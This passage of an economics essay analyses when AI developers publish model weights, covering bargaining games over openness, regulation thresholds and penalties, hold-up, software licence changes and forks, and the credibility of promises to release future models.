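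*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models has shrunk since 2023, and that the number of open-weight models has grown faster than the number of closed ones. In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of the leading open-weight model, which by Raschka's count was only 64 days behind closed models. That fits the game only if Moonshot expected to gain a lot from reputation or little from fees. The game allows for either, but it takes both amounts as inputs, so it can't explain them.

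### What thresholds and penalties do

Some laws regulate open models less strictly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties, so the definition of "open source" affects developers' costs. In the game, a regulator sets a minimum value of w before the bargaining starts, and a developer that falls below it pays a penalty, which can be a fine or the cost of duties that an open model would avoid.

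Take the strong model again, with a reputation rate of 0.1 and the share held at 0.5. If the threshold is 0.2, the developer can earn 0.16 by complying or 0.40 minus the penalty by staying closed, so it complies once the penalty exceeds 0.24. The specialist's earnings rise from 0.50 to about 0.60. If the threshold is 0.5, complying would mean a loss of 0.21. The developer then pays any penalty up to 0.40, and above that it withdraws the model altogether, which leaves the specialist with nothing. Raising the penalty works in the first case and backfires in the second. (In the full game the two sides would also bargain over a new share, which moves these limits.)

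When the base model is weak, regulation can make both the developer and the specialist better off. Qiu and colleagues give an example with base performance of 0.1, where the developer keeps the model almost closed without regulation and each side earns about 0.048. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model to 0.6 and gets a 97% share of whatever it can still charge for under a new bargain. The specialist improves the model's performance from 0.10 to 0.27, and the developer earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

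The developer and the specialist need a penalty to reach a deal they both prefer because the developer chooses openness after the share is settled. Without a penalty, the developer could accept the 97% share, keep the model closed and earn 0.092, while the specialist would get 0.003. The specialist would never agree to that share with only an assurance that the model will be open. The penalty is a commitment device in Schelling's sense, and it must exceed about 0.035, which is what the developer would gain by going back on the deal.

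Two formulas in the July 2025 version need correcting. Under the first, the specialist takes part only if w is at most (1 − d)/(c − d). This is right when c is larger than d, but when c is smaller, the denominator is negative and the inequality should flip. With d = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the printed limit is −1.25, which would exclude the specialist at every level of openness. The correct condition is that 1 − d(1 − w) − cw is at least zero, which always holds if c is no more than 1. The second formula, the upper bound on useful thresholds, uses the same fraction and so has the same problem.

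The other formula gives the smallest penalty that makes a developer comply. Its derivation assumes that final performance is the same whether or not the developer opens the model, although the purpose of opening it is to raise performance. For the weak-model example, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 0.195, while comparing the developer's actual earnings gives 0.035. The paper's own penalty of 0.05 does produce compliance in its example. The qualitative findings still hold after both corrections, but a regulator shouldn't take numbers from either formula.

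The version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), keeps the main conclusion that whether a regulator should raise the threshold or the penalty depends on how good the base model is. Rules can help both the developer and the specialist when the base model performs poorly, but the earlier version found that for strong models, regulation can at most move money from the developer to the specialist. A definition of openness that works well one year could therefore do harm a few years later as models improve.

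### Where the assumptions strain

In the openness game, the specialist sees w before it spends anything, like a firm that has already downloaded the weights. A firm that prepares in July for an August release knows only what the developer has said. With the strong model and the higher reputation rate, the developer earns 0.40 by staying closed and loses 0.275 by opening, so a firm that knows these figures should ignore a promise to open. It can believe the same promise about the weak model, which the developer wants to open anyway. Competition can give the developer another reason to stay closed. In the two-period game of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), the first developer can lose the second period by being too open early on.

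Both games also assume that the two sides agree on the share first and stick to it. Laufer and colleagues mention the hold-up problem only as related work. Hold-up means raising the price, or worsening the terms, after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover. In the earlier example, the cheap specialist adds 1/3 in return for a third of the revenue. Once that work is done, the developer could demand all the revenue. It would then earn 0.556 instead of 0.333, and the specialist would lose 0.056. A specialist who expects this adds nothing, which leaves the developer with at most 0.25, so the developer would be better off if it could not change the terms.

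Commercial fine-tuning offers many opportunities for this. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how closed-model providers charge a firm one fee for fine-tuning, usually based on the amount of data, and another each time it uses the result. The firm first has to prepare and upload its data. Lawyers, domain experts and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions for the legal assistant CoCounsel. A firm could take such data to another provider, so only part of the investment is at risk, but the adapted model stays on the original provider's computers. With downloaded weights, the specialist often takes the file under a public licence, and neither side negotiates a share.

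The game also represents openness with a single number, w, so it can't distinguish between kinds of openness. *Unbundling AI Openness* points out that a model can have open weights and closed training data, or clear documentation and limits on deployment. Raising w makes fine-tuning cheaper, shifts hosting costs to the user and reduces the developer's fees, all at once. Moonshot's K3 licence separates these effects, since its extra clause for large hosts makes the same weights much less open to them than to a bank that uses the model internally.

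The most important assumption for safety is that followers are benign. In both games, revenue rises with performance and nobody outside the bargain gets hurt, so someone who fine-tunes a model to write malware would count as a contributor. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety risks, and Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari have since added a safety floor to the original game.

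*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) focuses on harmful followers and compares ways of releasing a model that both attackers and defenders could use. If the developer withholds the weights, each group looks for a substitute, for example by stealing a model or waiting for a foreign release. In the baseline, which uses illustrative values rather than measurements, skilled attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find one and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders would have an equivalent model anyway. Publishing at the start would therefore help an additional 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders.

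That comparison favors publication if it leaves out opportunists, meaning people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't look for a substitute. Including them makes publication look worse, because it gives nearly all of them a capability they lacked. Commey also adds a one-time cost for releasing weights, since nobody can recall them, and finds that each of four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, comes out best under some assumptions. Commey assumes that the laboratory can commit to whichever policy it announces. This is a mild assumption for published weights, but under controlled access the laboratory could still publish later, and everyone who had planned on the delay would lose it.

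## Why would a developer give up control of its weights?

A developer that wants specialists to fine-tune its model can avoid the hold-up problem by giving up the power to change the terms later. Publishing the weights does that, at least for the version it publishes.

### Hold-up in one example

Suppose a firm can fine-tune a model at a cost of 4 and earn revenue of 10 from the result. If the model is closed, the adapted version stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can raise its fee to 10 once the work is finished. The firm has spent the 4 either way, so paying the fee is no worse than shutting the product down. But the firm can foresee this, so it never fine-tunes the model, and both sides earn 0. A promise to charge only 3 wouldn't help, because the developer would gain another 7 by breaking it.

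Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, and the firm could run them on its own machines at a cost of 3. The developer can still sell hosting, at no cost to itself by assumption, but the firm won't pay more than 3 for it. The firm fine-tunes the model, pays the fee of 3 and keeps 3. The developer also earns 3, more than it earned with full control.

The result depends on how much the firm's alternative costs.

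| Situation | Highest fee the developer can charge | Firm earns | Developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 10 | 0, doesn't invest | 0 |
| Published, self-hosting costs 7 | 7 | 0, doesn't invest | 0 |
| Published, self-hosting costs 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Published, self-hosting costs 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Published, another host charges 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The firm invests as long as its alternative costs less than 6. The developer prefers weights that are expensive to run, up to that limit. Beyond it, publishing the weights doesn't help, because a firm that can't afford to host the model is as exposed as a customer of a closed one. A model as large as Kimi K3 may well be too expensive for a firm to host.

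The example also gives the developer all the bargaining power, which is probably too pessimistic. If the two sides instead split the gains from cooperating equally, the closed developer takes 5 of the 10 and the firm keeps 5. That covers the fine-tuning cost of 4, so the firm still invests. Publishing would then cut the developer's income from 5 to 1.5, which is half of the hosting cost the firm saves by using the developer's service. If fine-tuning costs 6, the firm won't invest in the closed model, so the developer earns 1.5 by publishing and nothing by staying closed.

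### Inviting competitors in

Economists made this argument decades ago about second-sourcing, in which a company with a new product arranges for a rival to supply it too. Farrell and Gallini (1988) showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* that a monopolist can profit from inviting delayed competition when customers have to pay setup costs. Customers know that the monopolist can't guarantee low prices after they have paid those costs, but the prospect of a competitor provides that guarantee. As in the bargaining example, the size of the setup costs matters, because when they are small the monopolist can typically earn just as much without any commitment.

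Michael Schwarz and Yuri Takhteyev applied the idea to open source software in 2009. They argued that hold-up discourages investment when users must invest in something that complements the software, the return depends on the vendor's later cooperation, and the two sides can't write a contract covering that later relationship. The last condition is the easiest to dispute for AI, because a large customer can negotiate a fixed price for several years. It is harder to write a contract that covers everything else that matters, such as how quickly the service responds or how well a replacement model will do the customer's job.

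The developer could also pay the firm to do the fine-tuning. In the first example, it could give the firm 4 at the start, charge 10 later and earn 6, which is better than publishing. But then it has to know that the firm did the work well. Niedermayer (2007), in *On Platforms, Incomplete Contracts, and Open Source Software*, quotes an Intel director recounting a rumour that IBM spent a billion dollars on applications for its OS/2 operating system. The companies it hired supposedly delivered the programs and considered the job done, while IBM had expected them to sell the programs too.

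In Niedermayer's model, a company owns a platform, such as an operating system, and one application for it. An outsider may build a second application. The owner first decides whether the platform will be proprietary, jointly controlled through a standards body, or open source. Both sides then invest and later renegotiate. If the platform is proprietary, the owner can threaten to damage the outsider's product, for example by withholding the details of a new software interface. If it is open source, neither side can block the other, so Niedermayer calls openness a warranty against expropriation.

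Suppose investing x in an application adds 2√x to its revenue, and investing x in the platform adds 2√x to the revenue of each application. Suppose also that the owner of a proprietary platform could threaten to destroy 80% of the outsider's revenue. They settle by splitting that 80% evenly, which leaves the outsider with 60% of its revenue.

| Arrangement | Share the outsider keeps | Outsider invests in its application | Owner invests in the platform | Joint profit |
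|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner buys the outsider's firm | 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Proprietary platform | 60% | 0.36 | 1.96 | 4.48 |
| Open platform | 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 |

(Joint profit leaves out the owner's investment in its own application, which is the same in all three cases.) Openness raises the outsider's investment and lowers the owner's, because the owner no longer gets a share of the value its platform creates for the outsider. With these numbers, the proprietary platform is best. But the open platform yields a higher joint profit than the proprietary one once the outsider's work is more than twice as productive. If it is three times as productive, joint profit is 12 with an open platform and 11.2 with a proprietary one. This is Niedermayer's main result, that open source is best when investment in applications matters more than investment in the platform.

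But the owner cares about its own profit. In the second case it earns 6.28 from a proprietary platform and only 1 from an open one, as long as the outsider takes part. So it would open the platform only if the outsider would otherwise stay away and losing the outsider would hurt the platform's sales. Even then, Niedermayer notes, it would rather pay the outsider to join, if it could.

The model also requires that neither side can prove to a court how much the other invested, that whoever owns a piece of software can use it without its author's help, and that one user's access takes nothing away from another's. Weights and fine-tuned models fit these conditions fairly well. But frontier models are so expensive to train that investment in the platform matters a great deal, so for them the result favours closed models. It favours open weights where existing models are good enough and most of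 the remaining value comes from adapting them to particular uses, such as tax law. Niedermayer also cites Kevin Boudreau's study of handheld computers, which found that more open platforms attracted more investment in applications and less in the platform itself.

### When someone else has already published

A developer may not need to publish its own weights if a rival has published similar ones. In the earlier example, the firm spends 4 on fine-tuning. If 2 of that goes on preparing data it can reuse, the firm can respond to a higher fee by adapting the rival's model for another 2 and running it for 3. The closed developer therefore can't charge more than 5, so the firm invests and earns 1. The closed developer earns 5 and keeps its weights private.

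Some evidence suggests that open-weight models restrain closed developers in this way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what companies charge to run models, found that each major open release led closed competitors to make measurable price cuts. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight releases cap what closed providers can charge for a given quality, even if no customer switches. It also mentions industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored those of other Chinese providers since early 2025.

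This makes hold-up a weaker reason for any single developer to publish. Sudden price rises are also probably not the main danger for customers of closed models, since *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* documents a 600-fold fall in prices. A firm that has adapted a model might worry more that the provider will retire it or replace it with one that behaves differently.

Published weights don't guarantee a good second supplier. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested six open-weight models at competing hosts and found that the same model could differ sharply in quality, speed and availability. Expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality. One host's copy of a model did nearly as well as expected on factual questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning problems. A firm that plans to switch hosts if its current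 one raises prices needs to test the alternatives on its own tasks first.

### Do firms build more on open weights?

People build a lot on open-weight models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found family trees that run for many generations, as people modify models that others had already modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and another 16% to models made by continuing the original training on more text.

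*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models. Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%, but it stayed near a tenth even though Meta released few models over the last year of the data. On OpenRouter, where customers can switch models easily, Llama's share of open-weight traffic fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used models each month, so some use may have gone uncounted. Llama's share of derivatives may have held up better than its share of traffic because people who had learned to adapt Llama were slow to leave it, or simply because hobbyists like small Llama models.

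None of these counts can show that openness causes investment. Models that firms fine-tune on a closed provider's computers don't appear on Hugging Face, so there is nothing to compare the public derivatives with. The counts also miss private derivatives of open-weight models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. It disclosed this only after releasing the model, according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

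Firms' stated reasons are more direct evidence, though only some of them concern openness. Two committees of the US House of Representatives studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for a November 2026 report on Chinese models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), all three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Its chief executive had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap". Nobody in these accounts mentions fearing that a closed provider would later raise its prices. Flexibility is the stated reason closest to that concern, since a firm with full control of a model doesn't need anyone's permission to change it. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the committees called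 the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

### Separating openness from price and quality

Open-weight models are also cheaper, so their popularity may have little to do with openness. The committees' report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) through an API. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on a common index and cost 60% as much.

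A low price does not guarantee, however, that open-weight models will win the tasks on which firms would spend the most. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that even drastic price differences did not move all demand to the cheaper models. Customers used open-weight models for large volumes of less valuable work and kept paying for closed ones where mistakes were costly.

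In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) make the best attempt to isolate the effect of openness on adoption. They collected monthly counts of developers building on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They gave each model an openness score between 0 and 1 by averaging its scores on six items, including its licence, data and training details. They then used a regression to estimate how adoption changes with openness, controlling for price, benchmark quality, lasting differences between companies and market-wide changes from month to month.

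The estimated effect of openness on the logarithm of adoption is 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The median model in the data has a quality of 0.169, which gives an effect of about 3.9. For that model, moving one of the six items in the openness score up half a step, for example by replacing a custom licence with a standard open source one, raises the score by 0.083 and adoption by about 39%. The effect falls to zero at a quality of 0.43 and is negative above that. For the best model in the sample, with a quality of 0.575, the same change lowers adoption by about 16%.

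Jamison and Yu suggest that stronger models need hardware that many users don't have, which fits the earlier example, where publication did nothing for a firm that couldn't afford to host the model. But high hosting costs explain only why openness would stop helping, not why it would hurt. The regression assumes that the effect changes in a straight line as quality rises, which may be why the estimates are negative for the highest-quality models.

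The bigger limitation is that all 95 models have downloadable weights. The study can therefore show that a freer licence or better documentation attracts developers to a model whose weights are already public, but not what effect publishing the weights has. Jamison and Yu also have to assume that companies decide how open a model will be well before they know how popular it will be.

### What the developer gets when nobody pays

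The developer in the hold-up example earned 3 by hosting the model, but real developers often earn nothing from the firms that use their weights. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. In terms of the first table, competition between hosts has reduced the developer's fee to zero. The hold-up argument therefore explains why Airbnb would invest in Qwen, but not why Alibaba would publish it.

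A developer may give up control of its weights because it learns from what others do with its models. Jamison and Yu estimate that 100 more downstream developers are associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of a company's next model, on their scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and that expected future gains make up the difference.

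Jamison and Yu's estimates do little to confirm their account of the motive, though it may still be right. Their method assumes that every company chose the most profitable degree of openness, then attributes whatever current income can't explain to future gains. Its first step also assumes that each additional adopter is worth 2.5 to the company in the short run, while its second step estimates that value at 0.03. Jamison and Yu tried using the second figure in the first step, but the procedure was numerically unstable.

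The House committees' report instead describes the releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. This would be hold-up on a much larger scale. It could only work through later versions and updates, because nobody can raise the price of model weights that Airbnb already has. Anysphere seems to take the political risk seriously. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, it told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, even though it had built its product on one.

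### What publication leaves open

An availability promise covers weights that a developer has already published, while a maintenance promise covers work it hasn't done yet. The two can turn out very differently, as they have in business software. Several companies built popular programs under open source licences, waited until customers depended on them, and then put later versions under stricter terms.

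Redis, which sells services around a widely used database of the same name, promised in August 2018 that the licence "is BSD and will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018), referring to a standard licence that allows almost any use. In March 2024 the company dropped that licence for version 7.4 onwards (Willison, 2024, *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing*). Earlier versions stayed under the old licence, and within eight days a group of contributors had used version 7.2.4 to start a competing project, known as a fork, called Valkey.

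*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) compared this case with those of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, and Elasticsearch, a search engine.

| Program | Licence change | Fork | Who worked on the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Mostly Amazon employees |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, about a month later | 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations, none of whom had worked on Terraform |
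| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, eight days later | 29 regular contributors from 10 companies in the first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis |

All three vendors complained that other companies, often large cloud providers, were profiting from the software without doing a fair share of the work. This matches the last row of the first table, where a competing host takes most of the developer's income. So the openness that protects customers from hold-up can also leave the developer too little money to keep its promises. Moonshot's extra clause for large hosts addresses the same problem.

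The forks protected users fairly well. In the year before the licence change, 12 regular contributors from outside Redis made 54% of the changes to its code. In the six months afterwards, no outsider made more than a few. Foster (2026) reports in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that the original programs also lost some users to the forks, judging by activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, added an open source licence again in August 2024, and Redis did so in May 2025. Rachel Stephens of RedMonk, in an analysis cited in Foster's earlier paper, found no evidence that the stricter licences had improved the vendors' financial results.

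Users can't count on a fork to rescue them, though. Foster knew of about 18 programs that vendors had moved to stricter licences since 2018, and very few lasting forks. MongoDB's 2018 licence change produced none. RedMonk says many forks fail because they don't attract enough participants early on. It saw no obvious precedent for the quick start of Valkey, which had Amazon, Google and Oracle behind it. A vendor can also withdraw its support without changing the licence. Perforce moved development of its tool Puppet out of public view, and Broadcom put the ready-to-run software packages from its Bitnami business behind a paywall.

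People who fork a model are in a worse position than people who fork a program. The Valkey group had the complete source code, so experienced programmers could repair it and write the next version. OpenTofu's 31 contributors could likewise maintain Terraform's code. But weights alone aren't enough to build a model's successor, which also takes a great deal of computing power, so a similar group working in its spare time couldn't have trained the next Kimi model.

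Old weights limit what a developer can charge for a closed successor, but the limit weakens as they age. Suppose the firm in the first example can earn 12 with the new version, and that its fine-tuning carries over at no cost. If the old version still brings in 10 and costs 3 to run, the firm can make a profit of 7 by keeping it, so the developer can charge at most 5 for the new one. If better competitors reduce the old version's earnings to 4, that profit falls to 1 and the developer can charge 11. With open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier, this could happen quickly. A firm that adapts a model should therefore ask whether the investment will pay for itself while the version it already has is still useful.

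Whether a firm can expect more than that depends on the developer's reasons for continuing. A developer that sells access to the same weights it publishes has to repair faults for its own customers anyway, and sharing the repaired file costs it little. Foster recommends programs controlled by neutral foundations, where no vendor can change the licence alone. A foundation could hold the rights to a model in the same way, but it would still need someone to pay for training the next one.

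## When should downstream firms believe a promise of future release?

A firm that has adapted one model will eventually need a better one, and a developer's promise to publish its next weights changes what the firm does before anyone outside the developer has them. The firm may start preparing data for the new model, pause a project until the release date, or decide against a rival developer's model that it was about to adopt.

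### What an announcement does before release

Suppose a firm would earn 6 over the next year by building on a model it can get today. If it waits for promised weights and they arrive on time, it earns 10 because the new model is cheaper to run. If they never arrive, it starts late on the available model and earns 2. Waiting has higher expected earnings if the chance of release is above 50%. If the firm spends the wait on work it could use with any model, such as cleaning its data, it earns 4 when the weights never arrive, and the chance of release only has to be above one in three. The firm can therefore decide using a rough estimate of that chance, without settling whether the developer is honest, and a better fallback lowers the chance it needs.

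Promises matter more when a product becomes more useful as others adopt it, which economists call a network effect. A popular model, for example, attracts tools and ready-made derivatives. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that network effects can keep users from adopting a better product, because the first to switch bear most of the burden of incompatibility. Announcing the new product early can lead the market to adopt it instead.

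Suppose six firms must choose in June between model A, which is available, and model B, which is due in July. A is worth 4 to each firm, plus 1 for every other firm using it. B is worth 6, plus 1 for every other firm using it, but firms that wait for it lose 1. If nobody knows about B, all six choose A and get 9 each. A seventh firm arriving in July also chooses A, which is worth 10 to it, compared with 6 for B with no other users. If B's developer announces it in June and all six firms wait, they get 10 each and the seventh also chooses B. But a firm that waits alone gets only 5, so each firm has to judge both whether the announcement is true and whether the others believe it.

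Farrell and Saloner considered only true announcements. Software companies also make false ones, and the trade calls a product that arrives very late or never "vaporware". Levy's *Vaporware* (1996) models two rivals with equivalent products, one of which will release an upgrade on a date customers don't know. If customers expect the upgrade soon, they buy that firm's existing product now, because they want to belong to the larger network later. A firm whose upgrade is far off therefore has a reason to announce an early date, but only if customers would believe it. Levy describes successful vaporware as exploiting a reputation for telling the truth.

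The best-known measurement of such an effect comes from home video. In September 1997 Circuit City, then the leading American seller of home electronics, announced DIVX, a pay-per-view alternative to the DVD. It gave no firm release date, and DIVX reached the market about a year later. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, estimated that the announcement cut deliveries of DVD players to shops by about 20% for the rest of 1997, after allowing for price, season and the choice of films. The estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard (its t-statistic is 1.51, and researchers generally want about 2), but weekly figures are consistent with it. Deliveries fell through the last quarter of 1997, when Christmas normally raises them, and rose through most of the same quarter a year later.

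DVD recovered, and Circuit City abandoned DIVX in June 1999. Dranove and Gandal couldn't tell whether the original announcement was a tactic or honest optimism, but anyone who put off buying a player because of it went without one for just as long either way. Late products were also common in software. Dranove and Gandal cite a count of 123 programs announced between 1985 and 1995, of which only about half shipped within three months of the announcement date and more than a fifth took over nine months.

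Announcing a product can also reduce a firm's current sales, because customers may wait for the new one. Bao's *Vaporware* (2008) found that misleading announcements benefit a firm only if its market share is small enough and its new product is a large enough improvement. A developer with few paying API customers fits this description better than a market leader does, since it has little current income to lose. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established firm may also falsely announce a product to discourage rivals from developing the same one.

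### What a reputation is worth

When the US Justice Department accused IBM of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely, the economist Franklin Fisher and two colleagues defended the company. They argued that a firm quickly loses credibility and sales when it breaks promises, so deliberate falsehoods are unlikely. This argument holds only if the future sales the firm would lose are worth more than what it gains from the falsehood.

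We can make the comparison exact with a repeated game. In each model generation, the developer promises to publish its weights, firms invest in preparing for them, and the developer then decides whether to publish. It earns 3 if it publishes and 10 if it doesn't, because the firms have already invested and it can charge them for access to a closed model, as in the hold-up example. But once it breaks a promise, no firm trusts it again, and it earns nothing in later generations.

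Let b be the discount factor, which is the value today of earning 1 in the next generation. A developer that always keeps its promises earns 3 + 3b + 3b² + ... = 3/(1 − b). It publishes if this is at least 10, which requires b to be at least 0.7. At b = 0.8, for example, keeping promises is worth 15, so the developer publishes. At b = 0.6 it is worth 7.5, so the developer breaks its promise, and firms that know this shouldn't prepare.

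The discount factor, b, is the developer's patience multiplied by the chance that there will be another generation. If the developer values the next generation's income at 90% of today's, that chance must be at least 78% for downstream firms to believe its promise. A developer that is running out of money, or plans to leave open-weight models, can fall below this even if it has kept every promise so far. If the chance drops to 60%, b is 0.54, and downstream firms can no longer rely on the developer's interest in being trusted later.

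Cooperation in this game depends on nobody knowing which generation will be the last. If everybody knows, the developer will take the 10 in that generation, so firms won't prepare for it. The developer then has no trust to lose by breaking its promise in the generation before, so firms won't prepare for that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including the first.

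The other numbers can change as well.

| Change to the game | Smallest b at which keeping the promise pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| After a breach, the developer can still earn 1 per generation | 0.78 |
| New managers gain only 2 by keeping the promise | 0.80 |
| A much stronger model raises the gain from breaking it to 20 | 0.85 |
| Firms trust the developer again after one generation | Keeping it never pays |

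New managers may prefer to sell closed models, in which case they gain less from publishing than their predecessors did. They may also care less about a reputation that someone else built, which lowers b. A manager who expects to leave before the next generation of models also has less reason to keep the promise, because a successor would bear the consequences of breaking it.

A promise to release an unusually strong model is harder to believe, and that is the model downstream firms most want. A developer with a b of 0.8 would keep publishing ordinary models, for which a breach would earn 10, but would withhold a strong one, for which a breach would earn 20. Its record of kept promises would be genuine, but it would come from easier decisions. A firm should therefore give more weight to a developer that has already published something it could have sold at a high price.

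It is probably too harsh to assume that a developer earns nothing after a breach. Firms lose little if they stop preparing early, but they would hurt themselves by refusing good weights that the developer eventually published. The second row of the table allows for this. In the last row, firms also forgive quickly, so the developer loses at most 3 in the next generation, which never outweighs the extra 7 it gains now.

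### When firms don't know what kind of developer they face

Downstream firms can rarely observe a developer's patience or its chances of building another good model. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) studies what customers can learn from an announcement in that situation. In its model, a firm launches a product in each of two cycles. Before each launch, the firm learns whether the product is strong or mediocre, and customers decide whether to wait for it. The firm always wants them to wait.

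If a firm calls a mediocre product strong in the first cycle, fewer customers will wait for its product in the second. This loss is greatest for a firm that is likely to have a strong product next time, so capable firms admit when their product is mediocre, while less capable ones claim it is strong. In the second cycle, a firm has no reputation left to protect, so customers learn nothing from what it says.

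Suppose, for example, that a firm's chance of producing a strong product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, that customers' waiting costs are spread evenly, and that a strong product earns twice as much per waiting customer as a mediocre one. If the second cycle matters as much to the firm as the first, firms with a chance above about 42% tell the truth and the others bluff. Customers who hear "strong" should then raise their estimate that the product is strong from 50% to 60%. If the second cycle matters only half as much, only firms above about 81% tell the truth, and hearing "strong" should raise the estimate by just one percentage point. Customers can always believe a firm that says its product is mediocre.

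Choi and colleagues also prove that customers who discount announcements properly are better off on average with them than without them, even though some are false. The proof assumes that one customer's choice doesn't affect another's. That assumption fails in the example with models A and B, so a false announcement there could draw everyone towards the worse model.

### How experience with one model changes the next decision

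So far the developer's gain from publishing has been a fixed number. The November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* shows how this gain can depend on what customers have learned from using the developer's earlier model.

The game has two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer supplies a model to a single firm, which adapts it for its own users. The developer sets a high or low fee and chooses how open to make the model, meaning how much information, tooling and legal permission it makes public. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the firm adapts and uses the model more. In the second period, an entrant offers a similar model at the low fee, and the firm either stays with the incumbent or switches.

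The incumbent's published work also helps the firm switch, because the firm can reuse public configurations and tools with the entrant's model. The firm's experience with the incumbent's model helps only with that model family. The firm stays when kQ is at least η, where Q is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how much it learned from each unit of use, and η is the incumbent's openness.

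The incumbent chooses among three strategies:

- Harvest means charging the high fee and opening fully. The firm uses the model now and switches later.
- Defend means charging the high fee but restricting openness enough to keep the firm.
- Dominate means charging the low fee. The firm uses the model more and so learns more, which lets the incumbent be fairly open without losing it.

The figures below use the values from one of the paper's illustrations, in which the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, full openness is 1.5, and each unit of use earns the firm 5 before costs.

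| Learning, k | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Use in period 1 | Incumbent earns in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.13 | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 9.49 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent would have to close its model almost completely to keep the firm, and would lose too much current revenue. It therefore opens fully and accepts that the firm will leave. Once learning is strong enough that k reaches about 0.19, keeping the firm becomes worthwhile, and the incumbent cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.32. As learning gets stronger still, the firm has more reason to stay, so the incumbent can open the model slightly more. When k reaches about 0.24, the incumbent switches to the low fee, and the extra use produces enough experience to keep the firm with openness at 1.14 or more.

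A law that requires full openness can backfire here, which the paper calls an openness trap. At a k of 0.26, the incumbent already chooses an openness of 1.41 out of 1.5. Forcing it up to 1.5 makes the entrant's model so easy to adopt that the incumbent stops trying to keep the firm and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13, despite the greater openness. Welfare, which counts both developers, the firm and its users, falls overall. It drops by about 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second, when the firm benefits from an entrant's model that is easier to adapt.

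The trap looks fairly narrow. With the same values, the law lowers welfare only when k is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. It raises welfare at a k of 0.25, and also throughout the Defend range, because the incumbent was already charging the high fee there. If some of the firm's experience carries over to other models, the firm is harder for the incumbent to keep and the trap can disappear. Other values could widen the trap, so it is worth checking how prices would respond to a law, but the result is only weak evidence that openness rules in general would cause harm.

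Another assumption, which matters for weights in particular, is that the incumbent collects a hosting fee even when the model is fully open. Competition between hosts would push that fee down, so Harvest may earn less than the table suggests.

The firm in this game also chooses its effort to maximise only its current-period profit, so a promise about the next period couldn't change what it does. The game is more useful for predicting what a developer will want when the promise falls due. Both developers open fully in the second period, but only because there is no third period in which a new competitor could benefit. A developer that expects another rival next year still has the first-period motive to hold back.

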